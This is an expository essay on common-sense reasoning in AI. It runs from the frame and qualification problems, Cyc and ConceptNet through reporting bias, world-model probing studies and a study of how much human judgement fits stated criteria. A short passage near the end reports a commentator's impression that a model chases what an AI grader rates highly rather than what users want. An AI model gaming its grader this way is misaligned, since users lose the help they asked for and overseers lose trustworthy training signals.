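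Some effects are also indirect. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a suitcase with two locks, where releasing one lock opens the suitcase only if the other is already open. Researchers call the difficulty of accounting for such indirect effects the ramification problem. A programmer can write an axiom for the spoon only if she thinks of it.

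The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem more or less solved, but philosophers have taken up the wider problem of how a robot could tell which of its many beliefs an action bears on. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant result is the bare shelf. A programmer might write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an endless regress. Jerry Fodor held that in principle anything a person knows could be relevant to anything else.

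People do not solve this problem perfectly either. They overlook consequences they could have worked out, as the diver with the weight belts did. Fodor answered that even a limited search has to stop somewhere, and nobody has explained how people choose a good place to stop. Chen and colleagues' falling-ball program offers a partial explanation for a simple case. When the imagined ball comes near an obstacle, the program adds that obstacle to its model, and it leaves out the rest, but at a party what matters may be far from the cup.

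### The qualification problem

Successor-state axioms shorten the list of things an action leaves unchanged, but not the list of conditions that must hold for the action to work. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. Nobody can list every such exception, and drivers start their cars without trying to.

McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When McCarthy says the puzzle mentions no bridge, the person replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When McCarthy excludes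 bridges, the person proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy gives the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

He is being silly, but in strict logic he is right, because the puzzle's words do not imply that the boat will float. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add "and nothing can go wrong with the boat", because people understand the puzzle correctly without it.

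Ordinary logic cannot copy them, for a reason that McCarthy sets out in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. If a conclusion follows from some facts, it still follows when someone adds more facts. A program that has derived "the boat will cross" therefore cannot take it back on learning of a leak. McCarthy's remedy, called circumscription, is a rule for guessing that the only exceptions are those that the known facts require. For the egg, the axiom would become:

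RawEgg(e) ∧ Hits(e, b) ∧ not SomethingWrong(e, b) → Cracked(e)

The program assumes that nothing is wrong unless it can derive otherwise. If the bowl is unspecified, it can now assume, as a person would, that the egg will crack, and withdraw that conclusion if given new information that contradicts it. The programmer can also add exceptions one by one without rewriting the axiom.

The method lets a programmer put off listing the exceptions, but she still has to add them. A program with this axiom will predict a cracked egg for the bowl of soft clay until somebody writes down that softness counts as something wrong. A person who has never seen anyone crack an egg on clay can work out what would happen from what she knows about clay.

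Assumptions of this kind can also give strange results. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who had helped to invent such logics, published the best-known case in the 1980s. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey called Fred. The program assumes that things stay as they are unless an axiom forces a change. On the natural reading, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, so the assumption fails once, when Fred goes from alive to dead. But the axioms also allow a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, for no reason, and Fred survives. The assumption fails once in this story too, when the gun goes from loaded to unloaded. The logic ranks both stories equally, so the program cannot conclude that Fred dies.

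Later researchers fixed this by having the program prefer stories in which every change has a cause. By then, many had turned to probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by the end of the 1980s probabilistic methods were clearly preferable in many applications. McCarthy doubted that they helped with the river puzzle, because a person who hears it never thinks of sea monsters, let alone judges them improbable.

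### Hayes's plan and why it stalled

In his 1978 *Naive Physics Manifesto*, Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, proposed that researchers stop working on toy examples and write down what ordinary people know about the physical world. They would cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, within one formal framework. They would include many facts for each concept, because a symbol like Hard has little meaning in a program until axioms connect it to denting, breaking and scratching. A committee would divide the work, with each member taking a cluster of related ideas, such as liquids or physical support.

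Hayes wanted to put off writing programs until most of the description existed. Getting a program to run usually takes small compromises, which he feared would spoil the description. He also thought people who build a working program too easily conclude that it represents its knowledge correctly.

The committee never met, and only about a dozen researchers did anything close to what Hayes had in mind. The size of the task was only one reason. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. People know that a small bump on a screw will cause more trouble than a small pit, but they struggle to describe the shape of a screw in everyday words. It is also hard to decide how general a rule should be. Watching a baker doesn't show whether she knows only that thinner dough makes more biscuits, or something broader about spreading a fixed amount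 of material over an area, which also applies to paint.

People's beliefs about physics may also contradict each other, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The students who caught a falling ball correctly and then drew its path wrongly had two conflicting models of its motion. If Hayes's committee wrote down both models as a single theory, the theory would be inconsistent, but if it wrote down only one, it would leave out part of what the students believed.

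Some researchers responded by writing theories of small, well-defined domains instead of trying to record what people believe. They checked that the theories gave correct answers that people would find obvious. Even these theories need simplifications. In *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers*, one axiom is that if nobody is handling any objects and none are falling, nothing moves except the agent. The paper acknowledges that this is not true in general, but it is good enough for working out what is in a box. Progress has also been uneven. According to Davis's survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, researchers know how to represent facts about time very well, but no other domain is close to being solved.

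A theory that gives correct answers about boxes may be useful to a robot, but it describes boxes rather than people's mental model of them.

McDermott, once a supporter of the logical approach (Reichgelt, 1987), gave it up in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). His main objection was that it treats most reasoning as deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and he no longer believed that most reasoning works this way. A doctor who infers a disease from its symptoms, for example, picks the best explanation, which could still be wrong. He also attacked Hayes's idea that researchers could write down knowledge first and decide later how a program would use it. The Fred example showed that even logics that allow exceptions, which had seemed to offer a way out, could fail on very simple stories.

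Other researchers disagreed about how far to follow McDermott. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely accepted his observations. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough in criticizing logic. McCarthy (1986), in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, still wanted a logical theory of everyday physics but thought Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track. Hayes had described events as regions of space and time, which McCarthy considered an unnecessary burden for most everyday reasoning. McCarthy and Hayes therefore agreed that common sense should be written in logic, but not on which basic terms to use.

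### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the answer was to write down far more common-sense knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in Texas to give a computer the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as that people stay dead once they die. Trained staff wrote this knowledge by hand in a formal language. Lenat expected that once the program had enough of it, the program could read and learn the rest by itself.

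Work on Cyc went on for about four decades. In a 2025 history of the project, the writer Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars. Cyc's builders divided the statements into many smaller theories, each consistent in itself but not necessarily with the others, so one could contain facts about vampires in fiction while another stated that vampires do not exist. This avoids one of the obstacles Hayes's plan had met.

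Small gaps still caused odd results. The textbook *Deep Learning* retells a story from the early 1990s in which Cyc processed an account of a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, but no rule that an object someone holds is not part of that person. It therefore treated Fred and his razor as a single thing and asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

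Lenat defended Cyc on the grounds that it could show every step it took to reach an answer, and that its staff could find and correct a wrong statement. Shortly before his death in 2023, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models, which often can't reliably show their steps or be corrected in this way, would benefit from working with a system like Cyc. His company also sold the technology, so it had some practical use.

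Critics say that Cyc never reached the promised stage of learning mostly by itself. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could and could not do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Cyc lacked enough statements, good enough reasoning, or something that statements do not capture. Johnston and Williams see a more general trade-off, in which projects that cover a lot of common sense tend to represent each part shallowly. They doubt that Cyc-like methods could reason in depth about, for example, a particular egg and a particular bowl.

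### Asking the public

Writing formal statements takes training, which makes it expensive. Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead asked the public to type ordinary facts in plain English. Within a few years, about 14,000 volunteers had contributed some 700,000 sentences. Researchers turned these into ConceptNet, a network of words and short phrases joined by a small set of relations. For example, a cake tin is "used for" making cakes, and heat "causes" cooking. By 2012, ConceptNet had 21 relations that worked across languages.

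Maarten Sap and colleagues released ATOMIC in 2019. Paid contributors wrote its several hundred thousand if-then statements about events. The statements focus on people and cover what someone probably wanted, how others will feel and what may happen next. For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment.

These collections were much cheaper than Cyc and have been useful for narrow tasks. Researchers at MIT extended ConceptNet with more than 200 statements about stereotypes to help detect bullying online. A program could use these statements to infer that a comment about wearing lipstick is more likely to be an insult if the writer directs it at a boy.

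The statements that contributors enter are much looser than axioms. "Heat causes cooking" does not specify how much heat, for how long, or what has to be in the pan. A human reader can fill in these details, but a program cannot. Contributors also tend to enter facts that seem worth stating. If asked about eggs, they are likely to mention shells, hens and breakfast. Few would think to add that an egg does not crack against something softer than its shell, although they rely on this whenever they put one down on a cushion. To collect such facts, a programmer would have to think to ask for them.

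The same problem affects text that people write for each other, since they have even less reason to state what their readers already know.

### Rules written by language models

Researchers have used language models to generate large collections of everyday facts like those in ConceptNet. These collections are bigger than the ones people wrote by hand, though their quality is often somewhat lower.

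In Wong and colleagues' program, a language model writes a new small model for each story instead of adding to a permanent store of rules. That small model can include a variable for an athlete's illness even though no programmer planned for one.

This approach avoids several problems that made earlier projects fail. The program can answer a question without a complete description of everything, and the small model can leave out sea monsters. Contradictions between models matter less because the program never combines the models into one theory. Researchers can also check the rules against people's judgements instead of relying on an expert's opinion that the rules look right.

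A language model that writes formal models as code still needs background knowledge. To model an egg and a clay bowl well, it has to include the hardness of the rim, which it can do only if it has learned that hardness matters. If it leaves hardness out, the code may run without errors and still predict that the egg will crack, as the first axiom did. Some AI safety proposals also depend on formal models of the world, and they would need a way to catch such omissions.

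## What written text carries and what it leaves out

Language models get most of their background knowledge, such as the fact that wet clay is soft, from text that people wrote for each other. This matters for premise 4, which says that people can give a machine only what they can state, as code or as data. Text contains what people state, and it also records how they behave when they write.

The sentence "She put it down before it spilled" describes what a woman did with a cup. It is also a trace of its writer's behaviour, since it shows that the writer placed "it" between "put" and "down". English speakers can say "put down the cup" or "put the cup down", but with a pronoun they say "put it down", not "put down it". Few of the people who routinely follow this rule could state it.

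A language model can learn the rule anyway. Its training text contains "put it down", "pick it up" and "turn it off" many thousands of times and almost never contains the other order, so training adjusts the model's weights to make that order improbable. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that language models show sentence structure can be learned from exposure to language alone. Models have learned many other rules of English this way, including ones nobody has written down, so premise 4 is false if "data" includes ordinary text.

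Grammar is unusually easy to learn from text, though, because every English sentence is an example of someone using English grammar. A library holds billions of these examples, but only descriptions of people carrying coffee. What a model can learn from text about carrying coffee depends on which details writers thought worth mentioning.

### Why books are full of green bananas

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". In the United States that year, motorcycle crashes outnumbered plane crashes by more than a thousand to one, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. A program that extracted general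 facts from text recorded almost a million times that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this. People leave out what they expect their readers to know already, a habit that the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they prefer to write about what is interesting. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) uses the linguistics term "common ground" for the understanding of the world that speakers share and so don't need to spell out. Because much of a world model is common ground, people leave much of it out of their writing.

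Bananas show how badly this can mislead a program that counts. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, report that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Suppose that 95 per cent of the bananas people write about are yellow and the rest are green. Suppose also that writers mention the colour of 1 per cent of the yellow ones, because yellow is what readers expect, and 60 per cent of the green ones. Out of 10,000 bananas, the text then contains

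9,500 × 0.01 = 95 mentions of yellow

500 × 0.60 = 300 mentions of green

so 300 of the 395 mentions, or 76 per cent, say green. A program that took these counts at face value would conclude that three bananas in four are green. Reading a hundred times as much text would only make it surer, since the proportion would stay the same.

The program could correct the bias if it had the rate at which writers mention each colour. Dividing 95 by 0.01 and 300 by 0.60 recovers the 9,500 yellow bananas and the 500 green ones. But the program cannot work out those rates from the counts alone. The text would contain the same 395 mentions if 76 per cent of bananas were green and writers mentioned the colour of about 4 per cent of bananas of either colour. The program needs other evidence to tell these two cases apart.

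### Clues to what nobody wrote

Text contains some evidence of what writers take for granted, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that provide it. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees normally have some.

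None of these writers states the fact in question. The one with the glass reports a piece of luck, and only the word "but" shows what she expected. Similarly, a shopper who complains that the bananas are "still green" shows that she expects them to change. Such sentences are behavioural traces of a world model, just as "put it down" is a trace of grammar, and a learner can use them to recover facts that few people bother to state.

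Gordon and Van Durme expect text to contain almost no clues to some of the most basic facts, because people know them before they can talk, or learn them by handling things. People know, for example, that an object can't be in two places at once, that solid objects keep their shape, and that nobody can grab something out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme offered no complete remedy, and the programs of 2013 could use such clues only when a researcher had written a pattern for each.

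### Whether bigger models correct the bias

Early language models mostly repeated the skew in what text mentions. Liu and colleagues describe asking RoBERTa, a model with about 335 million weights, to complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas. It ranked "green" first. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had found that text gives a colour less often for things with one typical colour than for things that come in several, so the most obvious colours are harder to learn from text.

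Liu and colleagues then tried larger models on 521 objects whose typical colours people had judged. For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour word found most often next to the noun in Google's books gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time. RoBERTa scored 43 per cent. Given five worked examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 20 per cent and the largest 82 per cent. The largest version of PaLM, a Google model, scored 81 per cent. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the raw counts.

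These models were trained only on text, so the text must have contained the information they needed, but Liu and colleagues cannot say where. The models may have used longer passages that describe an object's colour, or learned to give a colour word more weight after "most". People who were born blind also learn a good deal about colour from what others say, which makes the result less surprising. However, the result covers only one simple property, and a learner can't infer from text what no passage implies.

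Image captions are one test of that limit. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, mostly whatever people happened to write about the picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would suggest that the position matters. For similar reasons, people seldom count the objects, say what is missing, or add that a ball in mid-air is about to fall. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in a collection of two billion captioned web images describe where one visible thing is relative to another.

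The researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which had learned from all or part of this collection, on pictures of two household objects. The model had to choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", so guessing would score 25 per cent. The smallest design scored 31 per cent, and the other four scored between 26 and 28. More data and bigger networks improved counting but not answers to questions about position or before and after. Captions mention numbers more often, but even for counting, the researchers calculate that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

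Asking people for the missing information was much easier. Kamath and colleagues paid writers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an older dataset, 2 per cent of captions said what was absent and 2 per cent said what came before or after. When the instructions asked for both, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent. Requiring longer captions without naming these subjects only produced more of what people already wrote. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but had no reason to. The researchers could not afford to train a large model on such captions, but in a smaller experiment they raised the share of counting examples in a model's extra training from 7 to 39 per cent, and its counting score rose from about 51 to 54 per cent.

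So greater size corrected the bias about colour, because models could learn colours from other passages or from the pictures themselves. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found the same colour bias in web captions, yet models trained on both pictures and captions did well on colour. Greater size did not correct weaknesses where the captions gave OpenCLIP almost nothing to learn from. More recent models have overcome some of these weaknesses. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98 per cent on position and 97 per cent on before-and-after questions in Kamath and colleagues' tests, though only 65 per cent on captions containing "not". OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from asking people the right questions.

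### Walking to the car wash

Models from 2026 still make some mistakes that look like the effect of reporting bias. For example, some recommend walking in response to a question that spread among researchers: "If the car wash is 100 metres away, should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Articles about short journeys often recommend walking, but hardly anyone has a reason to write that you need to bring your car to the car wash.

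*The Model Says Walk* (2026) put the question to seven models in six wordings, and six of the models preferred walking every time. The researchers then varied the distance, which would make no difference to a model that treated the car's presence as a requirement. In the six failing models, the need for the car only weakened the preference for walking, and they switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Hiding the distance moved every model towards the right answer.

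Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 problems of this type. Each asks for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases. Eight models scored below 30 per cent. The more numbers a problem contained, the more often the models failed.

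Wu and colleagues selected problems that a strong model had already failed, so these scores do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Nor do they show that the models lack the knowledge. Four of the models sometimes mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact by itself in those cases, all four models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. This test did not cover cases where the model had noticed nothing. But an instruction to check first whether a task was feasible also raised scores substantially across the whole set, in both of the models that received it.

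It seems that these models had absorbed many of the facts that people leave out, but often failed to use them when nobody mentioned them. People do this too, like the diver who sank with three weight belts. The two best models in the test came out in April 2026, and scores rose with general reasoning ability, so later models may well do better.

### Boards, streets and orbits

A model could answer questions about colours and car washes using many separate associations. Researchers have tested whether training on sequences can produce something more like a map or an orrery by using small worlds whose rules they know completely.

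The best-known case involves the board game Othello. Mitchell describes how researchers generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves and trained a network to predict the next move. The network received only move labels such as F5 and F6, with no rules and no board, but it learned to predict legal moves in new games. The researchers then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, on the first network's internal activity, and its output correctly showed which squares held black pieces, white pieces or none. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network had built a representation of the board and was using it.

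Nobody had told this network the layout of the board, which is further evidence against premise 4. It is less clear how much this shows about ordinary language. Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* that a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, whereas no description in words determines the state of a kitchen. The network also relied on shortcuts. One was roughly that if the move B4 has not appeared before A4, then B4 is empty, which is not true of every possible game. Quanta Magazine calls such collections of rules of thumb "bags of heuristics" and says that today's models have these instead of world models. That contrast may be too sharp, since people also seem to rely on a mix of partial models and rules of thumb.

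Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a harder world by training networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks' directions were nearly always valid. The researchers then drew the street map that the directions implied. To favour the networks, they used real streets wherever they could and added an invented one only when a route could not otherwise work. The map still contained many physically impossible streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets, performance fell sharply.

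For two years this was one of the strongest pieces of evidence that good prediction can come without a coherent model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) has weakened it. A map drawn from a network's directions cannot show whether the network has a bad map or has a good one and loses track of where it is. The researchers changed the network's internal activity, watched the effect on its route, and established that it contains a street map and navigates by it. They argue that its errors should be explained by how it locates and guides itself on the map. The practical weakness remains, because a network with a good map can still fail to get a passenger around a blocked street.

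A similar question arises about planets. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and could predict from them where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the shapes by a force. Between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, it is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on orbits to see which of the two it would resemble, and report the result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). It predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems it had not met. They then gave it a small amount of information about the forces and looked at how it extended this to new cases. A network that already represented gravity should have needed little help. Instead, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsense.

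*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that a network did not learn gravity even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and tries to explain why. The failure fits training by prediction, which rewards only getting the next position right. If a network can already predict that position from the shape of the orbit, learning the force would not reduce its error further.

The taxi and orbit networks were both small and had learned from a single kind of data, so neither result applies directly to a large language model. But tests on language models show a related weakness. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lepori and colleagues gave language models a series of steps that wandered around a hidden layout. The models' internal activity came to reflect the layout, but the models largely failed to use it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models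 as simulators, reports that a model given only a prompt is unreliable at predicting what happens next in a text game, especially when the player doesn't cause the change, as with the bath that slowly fills. Models with extra training on such changes do much better.

### What a flower feels like

Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of human knowledge that text conveys worst. They took about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate them using the same instructions. Some scales were general, such as how exciting or how large a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through movements of five parts of the body.

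People rate the same things differently, so Xu and colleagues used the level of agreement between people as the standard. For each model and scale, they tested whether the model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's ratings did. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | Example | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
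|---|---|---|---|
| General | How exciting is a flower? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | How much do you experience a flower by smelling it? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do you experience a flower with your torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues suggest either that people rarely describe how they move when they interact with things, which would be another case of reporting bias, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The woman with the coffee also fits this pattern, since her advice left out nearly everything her arm was doing.

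GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales most closely connected with sight. This suggests that pictures supply some of what text omits, but the two models differ in many other ways. Other comparisons found little or no benefit. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), asked 30 models more than 1,700 questions about the senses, and those trained on images did no better than those trained on text alone. Oneata, Elliott and Frank, in *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025), found only a slight advantage for models trained on both images and text. One possible reason is that the language part of such a model often outweighs the part that processes the picture, so the model sometimes answers without using the image. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*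 (2026) cites evidence of this.

Feelings inside the body may be even harder to capture in text. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared three AI models from mid-2025 with more than 500 people who had rated the beauty of 347 photographs. The models largely agreed with people about which emotions go with beauty. But people who found a picture beautiful tended to report a sensation in the upper abdomen, and the models mostly did not reproduce this pattern.

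All these studies compare models with what people say about their experience. A person asked how much she experiences flowers with her torso may well be guessing, so a mismatch with her answer is weak evidence about what the model lacks. A match would not show much either, because a model could rate every movement as people do and still be unable to guide a robot's arm.

### Autor's prediction and Kambhampati's complaint

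In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers can automate a task if they can write down the steps, as with bookkeeping. They struggle with tasks that people do without being able to explain how, and Autor expected tasks that need judgement, common sense and flexibility to remain hard to automate. His examples included breaking an egg over a mixing bowl, recognising a species of bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph, and forming a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He discussed machine learning as a possible solution but doubted how much it would help.

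Some of these tasks have since proved easier to automate than others. Image models identify birds from photographs, and language models write persuasive paragraphs and propose hypotheses, though nobody has written down the steps for any of these. Breaking an egg has been much harder to automate, and progress there depends more on recordings of movement than on text. All four tasks rely on tacit knowledge, so that cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that engineers could collect enormous numbers of existing paragraphs and labelled photographs, but very few records of how people use their hands to break an egg.

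The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has the opposite worry. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), he complains that researchers who once tried to write everything down now make machines learn everything from examples, including what people could simply tell them. This wastes data and produces systems that are hard to inspect or correct. Worden illustrates the second problem with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, nobody can be confident about its next answer, because no general reason explains why the earlier ones were right. People can trust an ordinary calculator more because engineers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers.

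The orbit experiment also supports Kambhampati's argument. Newton's law fits on one line, yet training on billions of tokens of planetary positions did not produce it. A large language model has an easier route because its training text includes textbooks that state the law, rather than only traces of it. It can also write the equation into a program and run the calculation there, instead of relying on whatever its weights contain about gravity.

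People should therefore state what they know about orbits and multiplication. They can't fully explain most of English grammar, but examples have worked very well for teaching it to models. Much of human judgement falls between these cases. An editor, for example, can list some of the things that make a paragraph persuasive, and a model trained on her choices may or may not learn more than is on her list.

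## How much of human judgement fits into stated criteria

AI companies now train language models partly on lists like the editor's. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a network to predict which answer people will prefer. In a newer method, a language model scores each answer against a rubric or a constitution. A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as "states the main point early", and a constitution is a longer document about how the model should behave. For code and mathematics, a program can often score answers by running tests. In each case, an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

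Rubrics and programs cost less than asking people about every answer, and anyone can read and object to them. But a model gets no reward for anything the rubric or program leaves out. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't show how much a good list of criteria would miss.

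### Three ways to predict a judgement

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of human judgement fits into stated criteria. Their main quantity, the articulability gap, is how much better a network trained directly on human judgements predicts them than the best set of stated criteria does. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements were all made for other purposes, and include editors' choices, conference decisions, prizes, citations and votes on internet forums. They turned this data into 42 prediction tasks, and trained the full set of predictors on 28 of them.

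One of the tasks is to predict which stories readers upvoted, using about 96,000 short stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. The first predictor uses only programs, which can check features such as how a story is divided into paragraphs or whether verbs of action become more frequent towards the end. The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each story. Some of the most useful criteria were whether the story deliberately contrasts images and tones, and whether someone could read it aloud without stumbling. The third is a network with eight billion weights that is trained on the stories and votes and also receives the criteria scores as input. Each predictor should do at least as well as the one before, because anything a program checks can also be put into words, and the third has the whole text.

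Spangher and colleagues compare the predictors by AUC (area under the curve). On the story task, this is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen story from the rest. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The programs scored 0.609, the programs and written criteria together 0.665, and the trained network 0.792.

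To compare tasks, the researchers subtract the 0.5 that guessing would earn and calculate

share captured by stated criteria = (AUC of stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained network − 0.5)

For the stories, this is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 per cent. The other 43 per cent is the articulability gap as a share of what the network could predict, not of everything that makes people like a story, since the network also gets many pairs wrong.

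### Criteria nobody found

A longer list of criteria would probably not close the gap, at least on the story task. The researchers drew on more than 53,000 criteria from published rubrics, professional guides and forum rules, and had language models propose more by comparing successful and unsuccessful texts. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665, and a curve fitted to these results levels off at 0.668.

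They also estimated the value of the criteria they had failed to find, using a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest trap belong to species already on the list, few species are probably left. Here the "species" are criteria, and the estimate is

value still unfound ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is how much the last round of searching improved the AUC, and μ is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.006 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the bound is 0.006 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.004. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but very valuable criterion could break the bound. To test it, Spangher and colleagues cut seven of their searches short at 30 different points and checked whether the gains that followed stayed within the bound. They did every time.

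Better wording and better judges would not have helped much either. Optimising the instructions for each criterion added at most 0.05 on any task, and the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the scores made no difference.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

A trained network can also seem to judge better than it does because it has learned an irrelevant cue. If stories posted in the evening get more votes, a network that can infer the time of posting will predict votes even if it has learned nothing about what makes a story good. To find such cues, the researchers scrambled texts and tested whether the network could still predict the outcome. They checked whether a feature mattered only because it was correlated with something else, as when horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more upvotes. They also asked a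 language model whether each suspicious feature reflected the quality of the work or just how the item had been selected.

The researchers deleted some of these cues from the texts, such as signatures and automatic notices. For other cues, they compared only texts that were alike on the cue, or subtracted the part of the network's score that the cue could predict. Subtracting 70 cues on the story task lowered the network's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the stated criteria. Measured against this lower AUC, the criteria capture about 70 per cent instead of 57.

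The subtraction probably goes too far, because longer stories may also be better, in which case removing the effect of length removes some of the quality too. But it matters a great deal for the wider claim, because in ten of the 13 tasks where the researchers did it, the network did no better than the stated criteria. They reasonably regard those ten results as uninformative, but that leaves the gaps on those tasks much less certain than the gap on stories. Even on stories, someone could close the gap by using this lowest figure for the network and adding to the criteria's score the largest improvements found on any task for wording and for judges, though combining the worst cases seems too pessimistic.

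### Which judgements are easiest to state

The table gives average shares for 19 of the tasks, before this last subtraction.

| Domain | Example of a judgement | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Whether news outlets covered a press release | 89% |
| Mathematics | Which answer the person asking accepted | 88% |
| Software | Whether a project accepted a change to its code | 86% |
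| Law and policy | Whether a US agency responded to a public comment | 86% |
| Humour | How many upvotes a joke received | 85% |
| Creative writing | How many upvotes a story received | 61% |
| Academic research | Whether a conference accepted a paper | 61% |

The figure for academic research is uncertain because irrelevant cues explain much of the network's advantage on conference acceptance, and Spangher and colleagues do not treat that gap as settled. The gap on individual tasks can also differ from the average for their domain. It reached 26 per cent on one mathematics task and 28 per cent on one software task.

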